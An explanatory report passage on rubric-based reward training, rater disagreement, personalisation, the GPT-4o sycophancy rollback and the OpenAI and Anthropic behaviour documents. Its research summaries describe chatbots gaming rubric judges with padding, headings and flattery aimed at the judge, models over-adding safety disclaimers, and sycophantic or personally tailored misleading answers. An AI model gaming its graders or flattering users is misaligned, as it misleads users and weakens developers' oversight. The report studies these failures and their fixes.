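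Two results don't fit this pattern neatly. After training, answers met the criterion against false statements slightly more often, although the judges without the rubric rated their factual correctness much lower. Judges may search less carefully for errors when they also have about 25 other criteria to mark. When Gunjal and colleagues removed every pitfall criterion from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that the model writing the rubrics couldn't predict which mistakes would matter. If so, adding more machine-written pitfall criteria may not help.

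HealthBench's physicians gave more weight to mistakes, with 76.1% of the weight on presence-based criteria and 22.5% on absence-based ones. The trained model's overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 points on HealthBench questions, compared with 1.02 on the RubricHub questions. HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics don't explain the smaller drop, because the same model answered both sets of questions and never trained on those rubrics. Its answers also grew less on the HealthBench questions, from about 2,070 characters to 3,440.

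### Training on a random part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) suspected that chatbots exploit rubrics because the criteria never change. In *Rubric Dropout*, they removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They dropped the same ones for all answers to a prompt so that the scores remained comparable. A chatbot that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organised" would then earn nothing for the summary on many steps.

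They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, grade the answers. Without dropout, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter model on a science test peaked at 67.5% and then fell by about 22 points, while GPT-4o mini's score kept rising. By the end, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one reached the length limit.

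| Average late in training (8-billion-parameter model) | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA (science) | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16 points from its peak. A developer who stopped ordinary training at the peak would have had a better model than one who trained to the end with dropout. But finding the peak requires a good judge or something like the log-probability check. If the developer misses it, dropout does reduce how far the score falls.

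Dropout doesn't change which of two answers scores higher on average. If each criterion has a probability f of being dropped, the expected difference in points is (1 − f) times the original difference. In the example of the two medicines, the long answer with the wrong dose still wins in seven of the ten ways to drop two of the five criteria. It ties in two and loses only when both the symptom list and the headings are dropped. Dropout adds noise, especially when an answer's lead depends on a single heavy criterion. This discourages tricks aimed at one criterion, but the rubric as a whole still rewards the same things.

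Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. So the researchers also tried dropping similar criteria as a group, which improved Sonnet's scores further in both subjects and at every model size.

### Adding criteria during or before training

Other repairs are meant to fill gaps in the rubric. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria while the chatbot trains. For each prompt, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current chatbot and one from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into new criteria.

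One example question asks how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful, and another adds an unnecessary detail about solubility. Both get full marks until a comparison shows the difference. The method can also catch tricks that appear only during training, such as telling the judge that "the following advice is the most relevant". Some of the new criteria check that something is absent, including one against "over-specification and over-enumeration".

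Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in each training update is at most a constant multiple of the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding the right criteria lowers that limit. The proof assumes that the new criteria and their weights are correct, which in practice depends on the model that writes them.

They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on general questions and tested it on AlpacaEval, in which an LLM judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of a fixed opponent:

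| Training | Wins | Wins adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed rubrics written by people | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same rubrics with criteria added during training | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The fixed rubrics appeared to improve the chatbot greatly, but the whole gain disappeared after the adjustment for length. With the added criteria, a small but real improvement remained. On a hard science test, these criteria raised accuracy from 36.2% to 38.1%. The experiments didn't include medical questions.

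In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for gaps in rubrics before training started. One model wrote answers that met every criterion but contained a serious flaw, a second confirmed the flaw, and a third revised the rubric so that the answer would lose points. In one example, the original rubric checked only that the answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia met every criterion. After up to seven rounds, the revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method.

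They then used the rubrics to train three small chatbots for general conversation. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all of those adjusted for length or style. The adjusted results are better evidence than the raw win rates, though again all the judges were models and none of the training was medical.

Neither method would necessarily fix the rubric for the two medicines. That rubric deducts too little for the error, but it already has a criterion for correct doses, so a comparison would reveal no missing criterion. RubricArmor counts an attack as successful only if the flawed answer gets full marks, and the long answer gets 0.9.

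### Letting one error limit the whole score

In MetaRubric, the judge gives an answer three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion: whether it meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts toward the answer's credit. In the stent example, the chatbot never asked where the patient lived, so the score for required content should be near zero, whatever the first score is.

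Fan and Yoon also limit the reward for the answer as a whole:

rubric reward = min(weighted share of criteria, U) × (1 + Q)/2

U measures how well evidence supports all the claims in the answer, including claims that no criterion mentions. Q is the lowest of three scores for relevance, coherence and concision. Suppose the judge notices the wrong dose and gives the long answer U = 0.5 and Q = 0.6. The long answer's reward falls from 0.9 to 0.4, which is below the short answer's reward of 0.6. The short answer's reward doesn't change because its U and Q are both 1. Extra headings and symptoms can't raise the long answer's reward above the limit that U sets.

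After each stage of training, the full method also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the chatbot fails most often and rewrites vague ones. It adds a separate reward based on whether a small model can answer factual questions using only the chatbot's reply. Compared with basic GRPO training, MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points. On the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, the gains were 2.5 to 3.2 points.

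Other variants of the training algorithm achieved much of this improvement without MetaRubric's changes to the reward. They came within 2 points of MetaRubric on PubMedQA, and one did slightly better on HealthBench-Hard with the 4-billion-parameter model. Removing the evidence checks from that model's training lowered its HealthBench-Hard score by 1.2 points, but with one run per setting, a difference that small could be chance. The limit on the reward works only if the judge recognises that the dose is wrong.

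## Users who want different things from the same answer

Even a rubric for a single prompt is written for one kind of reader. Suppose a worried patient with a sore back, a nurse in the middle of a shift, and a researcher who studies drug interactions each ask a chatbot whether someone on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, can take ibuprofen. The medical facts are the same for all three. Taking both drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding, so people on warfarin should generally avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor advises otherwise.

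| Reader | Length | Format | Hedging | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | A short paragraph | Plain sentences, with what to do first | None on the main advice | A safer painkiller, and signs of bleeding that need urgent help |
| Nurse | One or two lines | The instruction first | Only exceptions that change what to do | The usual alternative, and whom to ask |
| Researcher | Several paragraphs | Headings and references | Uncertainty around each estimate | Size of the risk, types of study, how the drugs interact |

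Calling the combination safe would fail all three users, but an answer that is good for one could still serve another badly. The researcher needs to know that the evidence comes largely from observational studies, in which patients who took both drugs may have differed from those who didn't. The patient might read the same caveat as permission to take the tablet. An outside rater has to guess which of them is asking.

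### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. In 39% of all MultiPref pairs and 24% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

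They then read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause. One pair could have several causes, and the table leaves out some rarer ones.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
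| Factual errors and other faults | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusals on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |

When someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. A request for the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database, could reasonably be read in two ways. One answer described what such a server does, and the other showed a command prompt ready for input.

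Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. The percentages are rough because they come from hand-labelled samples of 50 to 100 pairs per dataset. They may also understate how often errors cause disagreements, because researchers sorting disagreements can miss a false claim, just as raters do.

Some disagreement also arises because individual raters are inconsistent. In a later experiment, people rated four chatbots and then ranked them, and their highest-rated chatbot was also their top-ranked one only 69% of the time. So two raters with identical tastes would still disagree fairly often.

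Reward models' scores mostly didn't reflect these disagreements. The models gave the winner about as large a lead when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even if the training data included every individual vote. On MultiPref, an LLM judge similarly picked a winner in 73.1% of the pairs that people agreed on and 73.8% of those that divided them. Training a chatbot on such scores pushes it about as strongly towards a style that only a small majority likes as towards one that nearly everyone likes.

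### What people value in different kinds of request

People's priorities also depend on what they ask for. Errors matter more in the solution to an equation, which one wrong step ruins, than in a poem. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of people and 32 language models, analysing each type of request separately. People were less sensitive to errors than the most advanced models. People also favoured answers that supported their views and disliked those in which a chatbot admitted its limits.

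Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, studied questions that need several sentences of explanation. They collected 1.3 million comparisons between answers to 300,000 questions, mostly from Reddit and Stack Exchange. On those sites, they counted a later comment as the preferred answer if it had more votes than an earlier one. For about 5,000 pairs, they scored nine qualities of each answer with automatic tools and fitted a regression that predicts people's choices from the differences in scores.

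| Quality | Weight in people's choices |
|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.59 |
| Completeness | 0.41 |
| Conciseness | 0.17 |
| Use of examples | 0.12 |
| Fluency | 0.09 |
| Factuality | 0.05 |
| Specificity | 0.04 |
| Grammar | −0.04 |
| Relevance | −0.31 |

The low weight for factuality is consistent with the finding that people miss errors, but it doesn't show that people don't care about errors. A language model estimated how many of an answer's claims were true, and mistakes in those estimates would shrink the weight. The negative weight for relevance is even harder to take at face value. Jahan and colleagues suggest that over-detailed answers scored well on relevance but lost votes. The relevance and coherence scores may also have overlapped because a language model supplied both, so the regression couldn't separate their effects properly.

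People didn't simply reward length in these explanations. GPT-4o picked the longer answer in 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed with the human choice. The regression matched people's choices 68% of the time, and GPT-4o matched them 69% of the time. Many of the mismatches may reflect disagreement among people that no single set of weights could predict.

### Datasets that record who the raters are

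Most preference datasets don't record who made each choice, so they can't show whether a divided vote reflects different kinds of people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links the ratings of 1,500 people from 75 countries to detailed profiles. Participants first scored what they wanted from a chatbot, then rated answers from 21 models in conversations of their own choosing. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little spread, while sharing the participant's values averaged 54, with scores scattered across the scale.

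People largely agree that they want true answers, but the reasons they gave in the conversations for choosing a model were only weakly related to what they had said beforehand.

Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep answers under 50 words to reduce the influence of length on scores. Longer answers still tended to score higher, as did those with numbered points or a closing question such as "Would you like to know more?", while answers with line breaks tended to score lower. These and other features of wording, including refusals, explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Models' scores also varied with the topic. Zephyr 7B, a small open model, did very well in conversations about controversial subjects but not when people could ask about anything, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

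No model suited a majority. Even the most popular one among Americans would be the first choice only 45% of the time when shown with three others, compared with 25% by chance.

The largest of these studies found more disagreement between age groups than between ethnic or political ones. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic ones. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. The rankings are of whole models, so they don't show whether older people wanted shorter answers, fewer lists or something else. *Your Mileage May Vary*, by Wang, Cercas Curry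 and Plaza-del-Arco, also found that people in different demographic groups preferred different answers to dilemmas.

A dataset can only record people's preferences among the answers they are shown. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their values varied far more than the values reflected in answers from 21 language models. When a model wrote four answers independently, only about 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. Asking for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%. The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. For each of 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers.

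Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied values, but the same problem presumably applies to length and format. If all four answers about warfarin are long bulleted lists, the nurse can't show that a one-line answer would have been better, and collecting more votes on those lists wouldn't help.

### What a single score does

In an example with invented ratings, developers average the scores of experts and novices, who need different things from an answer. Both groups rate a short, a medium and a long answer out of ten, and all three answers are correct.

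| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Novices | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Average with equal numbers | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Average with 60% experts | 6.2 | 6 | 4.8 |

With equal numbers of experts and novices, the medium answer has the highest average score, although it is nobody's first choice. Once experts make up more than four sevenths of users, or about 57%, the short answer scores highest. With 60% experts, for example, the 40% who are novices get the answer they like least. Giving each group its favourite would raise the average to 9 whatever the mix.

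Preference pairs make this worse because they don't record how much better one answer is. With equal numbers of experts and novices, every pair of answers splits evenly, so a reward model would score all three the same despite the compromise's advantage. With 51% experts, the short answer narrowly wins every comparison. Training that pushes hard enough towards the highest score would then give everyone the short answer, and nearly half of users would rate it 2.

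A ranking depends on who votes as well as how they vote. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports substantial differences between groups of Arena voters, measured by how often two groups prefer opposite models. A site with mostly expert visitors could therefore produce a ranking that is wrong for beginners, even if everyone votes carefully.

A reward model can at least learn to recognise a divided vote. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one to predict the average and the spread of people's ratings for each answer. In the example with equal numbers, the short and long answers would both have an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 3.5, while the medium answer would have an average of 6 and no spread. To flag pairs that are likely to divide people, they calculated

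|μA − μB| − λ(σA + σB)

where μ is an answer's predicted average, σ is its predicted spread and λ is a weight that they tuned. A low value means that the averages are close or the spread is large.

On MultiPref, this method had a 0.62 chance of ranking a divisive pair as more divisive than one that people agreed on. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The new model predicted individual preferences as accurately as the ordinary ones did. At 0.62, it would still raise many false alarms. It also detects that people disagree without showing which answer suits the person asking.

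### Asking the user

The simplest way to find out is to ask. "Is this for you, or for someone in your care?" would distinguish the patient from the nurse, though not the nurse from a worried relative. People seem to like having this control. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM two years later, asked 530 of the original participants how acceptable they found various kinds of personalisation. Ratings averaged 74 out of 100 for methods based on what people deliberately told the system, and 53 for methods based on inferences from their behaviour or background. When shown the preferences they had written in 2023, 92% said these still applied, so a chatbot might not need to ask often.

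Part of the obstacle is how developers score answers. On unclear requests, an LLM judge gave an average of 6.9 out of 10 to answers that asked for clarification and 8.5 to answers that covered several interpretations. Covering several interpretations also makes an answer longer, which may account for some of the judge's preference. Among the most divisive prompts in a popular benchmark, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found six where a model had asked for clarification, and that model lost on five of them.

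A chatbot could answer first and then ask whether the user wants more, which PRISM's participants seemed to like. That works for the nurse, who can stop after one line, but it is riskier for someone who would act on that line without noticing that it doesn't fit their case.

A chatbot that asks users what they want could still tailor misleading cues to them if it asks only about style. A user who requests confident answers without caveats will get guesses that sound like facts, unless the chatbot follows the request only when it has good grounds for confidence. Questions about purpose carry less risk, because the chatbot can use a reply like "I'm on warfarin myself" to decide what to cover, but not how to sound convincing. The user can also see what they asked for and change it.

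### Inferring needs from context

A chatbot can often guess who is asking from how the question is worded. "Pt on warfarin, ok to give ibuprofen?" looks like it came from a clinician, while "I've just taken one, should I be worried?" looks like it came from a patient. But a wrong guess does harm. In the example of experts and novices, a chatbot that guesses right with probability q and answers accordingly gets an average rating of 9q + 2(1 − q), which beats the medium answer only if q is above 57%.

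Personal profiles have been a poor basis for such guesses. In PRISM-X, each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. One model's instructions included a description of the participant, based on either demographic details or a summary of their earlier conversations and ratings. People chose its first reply 17.7% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the same kind of model without a profile. Much of this gap came from its shorter replies, and the Llama models used were far weaker than those of 2026. A current model might make better use of the same profile.

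Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate each participant, using that person's profile. Even when given the participant's conversations, it picked the participant's favourite of four models only 40% of the time.

Inferring what a user wants can change the facts in an answer as well as its style. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) found that profiles and stored histories push models towards content that fits the user but is incorrect. The researchers argue that the models have the knowledge, but the personal information distorts how they use it. This resembles the warm models' agreement with users' false beliefs, except that the user needn't state the belief in the current conversation. A chatbot could also infer which cues someone trusts from the answers they accepted, and supply those cues without the user noticing.

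### Personalised reward models

A developer can also learn each person's preferences from their own choices. PRISM-X tested a version of DPO that does this without a separate reward model. Along with updating the chatbot, training produces a short list of numbers for each user, which fills the space of ten tokens before every prompt. Training combines two losses, one with the user's own numbers and one with a generic set, so the model can also serve people it has no data on.

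| Model | Chosen after the first reply | Rating after a conversation, compared with the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the individual's preferences | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Trained on everyone's preferences together | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Standard Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | – |
| Given a written profile | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Most of the improvement came from training on a diverse group's preferences, and adapting to the individual added only about 1.5 points out of 100. That gain may be small partly because the data were limited. The typical PRISM participant had made only 19 comparisons, and hardly any of them involved a long answer because of the 50-word limit.

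Longer replies were also more likely to be chosen, with every extra 100 characters multiplying the odds by 1.57. First replies from the two trained models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 from the standard one, so the extra length alone would raise their odds by about 25%. The actual increases were 31% for the model trained on everyone and 46% for the personalised one, whose advantage remained significant after adjusting for length. Personalised training therefore seems to have captured more than a general preference for longer replies.

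Training also had some less welcome effects. On scales from 1 to 10, an LLM judge scored the two trained models 0.5 points higher for sycophancy and 0.6 points higher for trying to form a relationship with the user. It also scored them 0.5 points higher for specificity. After adjusting for length, ratings were 4.9 points higher for each additional point of specificity, 2.3 points higher for each point of sycophancy and 1.1 points higher for each point of relationship-seeking. The judge did not score accuracy, so specific but false details could also have raised ratings.

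These figures combine the pooled and personalised models, so they don't show that personalisation made flattery worse. Of the four approaches, though, personalisation leads most directly to misleading cues tailored to each user. If one person tends to believe answers with citations and another tends to believe answers in a friendly tone, training on their choices will lead the model to give irrelevant citations to the first and reassurance to the second. A developer who checks only the average across users might see no change in either cue.

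### Separate scores for accuracy and fit

The warfarin example suggests scoring what every reader needs separately from what varies between readers. Petrova and colleagues asked for separate verdicts on task performance, communication style, conversational flow, and trust and safety, as well as an overall winner. xAI's Grok 3 came second on task performance and eighth on style, a difference that a single overall ranking would hide. But Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on everything, which could mean that it was the best in every respect or that a good overall impression raised all its scores.

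Participants called 65% of comparisons a tie on trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% a tie overall. Perhaps few conversations raised such issues, or people couldn't tell which model was more reliable. In either case, asking ordinary users for a separate accuracy score won't produce a good one. Wu and Aji's crowd workers did no better when they judged accuracy alone. The accuracy score has to come from someone who checks the claims, while the user is a much better judge of whether the length and level were right.

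If a developer adds the two scores together, a good fit can make up for a dangerous error, as in the rubric for the two medicines. The developer can prevent this by first checking answers for false claims, then comparing the fit of those that pass. Personalisation could then affect whether a user gets the patient's paragraph or the nurse's single line, but not whether the advice is true.

Such a check leaves some room for tailored cues. An answer can contain only true statements and still leave out the warning that this patient needs, or state a weakly supported claim in the firm tone that she finds convincing. So the accuracy score should also cover whether the expressed confidence matches the evidence and whether an omission would mislead this reader. Judging omissions requires knowing something about the reader, so even the accuracy score can't be entirely the same for everyone.

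## What OpenAI and Anthropic write down as a good answer

A company that serves hundreds of millions of people also needs a general standard for a good answer. OpenAI publishes one as its Model Spec, Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and both companies use these documents in training. But a written standard has little effect unless someone measures whether the model meets it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a model that broke its existing written rule against flattery.

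### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the 27th the company had noticed a problem. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

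Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Prepared test questions, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A trial with a small number of users, measured by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
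| A test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI released the model because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Some expert testers had worried about the change in tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. A larger trial would only have measured more precisely how much users enjoyed the flattery.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal subtracts 1 point from a flattering answer and each of three changes adds 0.4. With any one change, the net reward for flattery is −0.6, so training discourages it, but with all three it is +0.2, so training encourages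 it.

In a shorter account from a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which led to answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The company planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better measure than a quick thumbs-up, but someone can hold a false belief for months and still be satisfied.

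The changes in the second account go further. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking a release over hallucination, deception or personality problems, even if user trials looked good. Previously, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress.

### Accuracy, length and format in the earlier Model Spec

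The first Model Spec, from May 2024, was fairly brief on these subjects. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Express uncertainty" and "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among the default behaviours. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, describes one section on formatting and delivery and another on a warm, empathetic conversational style.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) is much more detailed and assigns each instruction a level of authority. A user can override a user-level instruction only by asking explicitly, but the context of a conversation can be enough to override a guideline.

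| Subject | What OpenAI asked of the model | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Get every factual claim right. When unsure, look it up, hedge or decline, and leave out uncertain details that aren't essential | User |
| Sycophancy | Give the same facts however the user phrases the question | User |
| Uncertainty | Express doubt when it would, or should, affect what the user does | Guideline |
| Length | Be thorough, but avoid redundant text and excessive hedging | Guideline |
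| Format | Use Markdown, with bold text and lists only where they help the reader scan | Guideline |

OpenAI therefore protected accuracy more strongly than format. Its guidance on expressing uncertainty had only the weaker protection, although under the user-level rule against lying, the model was also supposed to clarify uncertainty where needed. It's unclear which would take priority with a user who seems to want firm answers but hasn't asked for them.

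Some of the Spec's examples separate presentation from substance well. In one, a user asks how many large animal species died out in the last ice age. The model may answer "100-150" but not "127", because the exact number implies knowledge it doesn't have. In another, someone asks how many piano tuners work in Chicago. A good answer estimates about 100 and then lists its assumptions. OpenAI also shows a bad answer in the same format, with an estimate of a million. An estimate of 400 would have been a harder test, because even a careless judge would notice that a million tuners would be more than a third of the city's residents.

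### Ranking confident and hedged answers

The 2025 Spec's most precise statement about confidence is a ranking of five outcomes, from best to worst: a confident correct answer, a hedged correct answer, declining to answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

This looks like a complete rule, but it doesn't settle when a model should hedge. To train on the ranking, a developer has to turn it into numbers, and different numbers lead to different behaviour. Both of these invented scorings follow OpenAI's order:

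| Outcome | Scoring A | Scoring B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 2 | 3 |
| Hedged and right | 1 | 2 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Confident and wrong | −2 | −6 |

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. Under scoring A, a confident answer earns 4p − 2 on average and a hedged one earns half as much, 2p − 1. Hedging is never the best choice, because a confident answer earns more when p is above one half, and when p is below one half both averages are negative and the model should decline.

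Under scoring B, a confident answer earns 9p − 6 and a hedged answer earns 3p − 1. The model should now decline when p is below one third, hedge when p is between one third and five sixths, and sound confident only when p is above five sixths.

OpenAI also told the model to state its doubts more explicitly when a mistake could cause serious harm. In effect, this penalises a confident wrong answer more for a question about medicines than for one about films. The size of the penalty is still a matter of judgement, even though the ranking looks like a rule.

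### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 because, according to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, its models are becoming smarter and taking more consequential actions. The models therefore need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation.

The new version has five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises:

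- Faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of the other four, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- Harm minimisation means respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.
- Honesty and transparency mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of.
- Human agency means making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves.
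- Care means attending to the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on.

OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance, so that style can adapt to what people prefer. That makes sense for users who need different things from the same answer, such as the nurse and the researcher asking about warfarin. But users' reactions helped make GPT-4o flattering, and a model that learns style from them could pick up misleading cues again.

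The new Spec partly protects against this. The model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and it shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks the person wants to hear. Sounding confident without good grounds would also conflict with the value of honesty.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what a user really wants. OpenAI says the model should point out what the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them.

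Mowshowitz's main complaints are that OpenAI removed or played down instructions to love humanity and be curious, which he doesn't regard as matters of style, and that many of the new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The second complaint matters more for hidden errors, because the hard cases there are wrong answers that look right.

### Anthropic's constitution

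Anthropic's earlier 2023 constitution was a list of standalone principles. In the training method Anthropic developed for such lists, a language model read two answers and one principle, then chose the answer that fitted the principle better. The principles were therefore instructions to an LLM judge, and the method had all the weaknesses of such judges.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. Anthropic argues that a model that understands the reasons can handle situations nobody foresaw. It also worries that narrow rules teach the wrong lesson. For example, a model that must always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't help, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping the user. The medical model trained on rubrics showed a similar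 habit, meeting far more of the criteria for safety disclaimers after training.

Anthropic says Claude should basically never lie, including white lies. It also shouldn't create a false impression through selective framing or technically true statements (paltering). Claude may choose what to emphasise and deliver bad news kindly, but it should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Training for warmth made other models less accurate, so it may be hard to make a model both kind and honest.

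Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated, which means expressing neither more nor less confidence than it has. OpenAI's 2025 Spec was more practical, offering sample phrases such as "I think" and "It might be" and advising against percentages unless someone asked for them. A single answer can't show whether a model is calibrated. To check, someone has to translate phrases like "I think" into numbers and compare them with the model's accuracy over many answers.

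Anthropic defines helpfulness as more than following instructions. Claude should read a request neither too literally nor too liberally, consider the goal behind it, and care about the person's long-term wellbeing while respecting their right to decide. It shouldn't flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance for its own sake. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, so that people return because it does them good. A count of return visits would also include compulsive ones, so a developer who used it as a reward could easily train a model to encourage compulsive use.

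Anthropic also asks Claude to act as a highly conscientious professional would, which includes doing careful work even if no one will check it. This is the most direct response in either document to the problem of raters who miss errors. But this behavior is very hard to train with those raters, because careful and careless work look the same to someone who doesn't check.

### Precise rules and broad principles

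Anthropic gives arguments for both rules and judgement in its constitution. Rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder to manipulate. But the people who write them can't anticipate everything, and a model that follows them rigidly may defeat their purpose. Anthropic generally prefers judgement and keeps firm rules for cases where a mistake would have severe consequences or judgement may not be reliable enough.

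Mowshowitz sees the two companies' approaches moving apart. He describes OpenAI's values as rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the October revision may have widened the difference. But OpenAI's stated reason for the revision is close to Anthropic's argument for judgement. The documents also overlap, since OpenAI asks for judgement where instructions don't cover a case and Anthropic has some absolute prohibitions.

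Precise rules are useful in training because different judges will usually reach the same verdict. But a model can satisfy a rule's wording and miss its purpose, as the medical model did when its rubric scores rose while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers. A broad principle such as "do work that people can rely on" leaves fewer such gaps, because padding and false claims both violate it. The judge still has to decide what counts as reliable, though, and a tidy, confident answer may look more reliable than it is.

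A user wants to paint the walls of a room that is 5 metres long, 4 metres wide and 2.5 metres high. The paint covers 10 square metres per litre, and the job needs two coats. Ignoring doors and windows, the walls have an area of 45 square metres, so the user needs 9 litres. A chatbot replies with clear headings, the correct wall area, coverage and number of coats, and good advice about preparing the surface. But it recommends buying 4.5 litres, which is enough for only one coat.

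| Criterion | A judge who does the sum | A judge who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gives wall area, coverage and number of coats | met | met |
| Uses clear headings | met | met |
| Recommends 9 litres | not met | not met |
| Every factual claim is correct | not met | probably met |
| The user can rely on the answer | not met | probably met |

Only the third criterion catches the error no matter who is judging, because its author did the calculation in advance. But it applies only to this room and misses every other mistake. An answer that recommended 9 litres and told the user to apply the second coat after five minutes would pass.

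The fourth criterion is close to OpenAI's 2025 rule on accuracy. It sounds precise, but it fails in the same way as the broad principle below it, because the judge still has to find the mistake. For hidden errors, the wording of a criterion therefore matters less than whether someone has checked the facts, either beforehand or while judging.

Once a judge has noticed the error, the broad principle works better than a checklist. The answer meets two of the first three criteria, so with equal weights it would score 67%, even though its main recommendation would leave the user with half the paint they need. A judge who applies the principle can treat that mistake as decisive.

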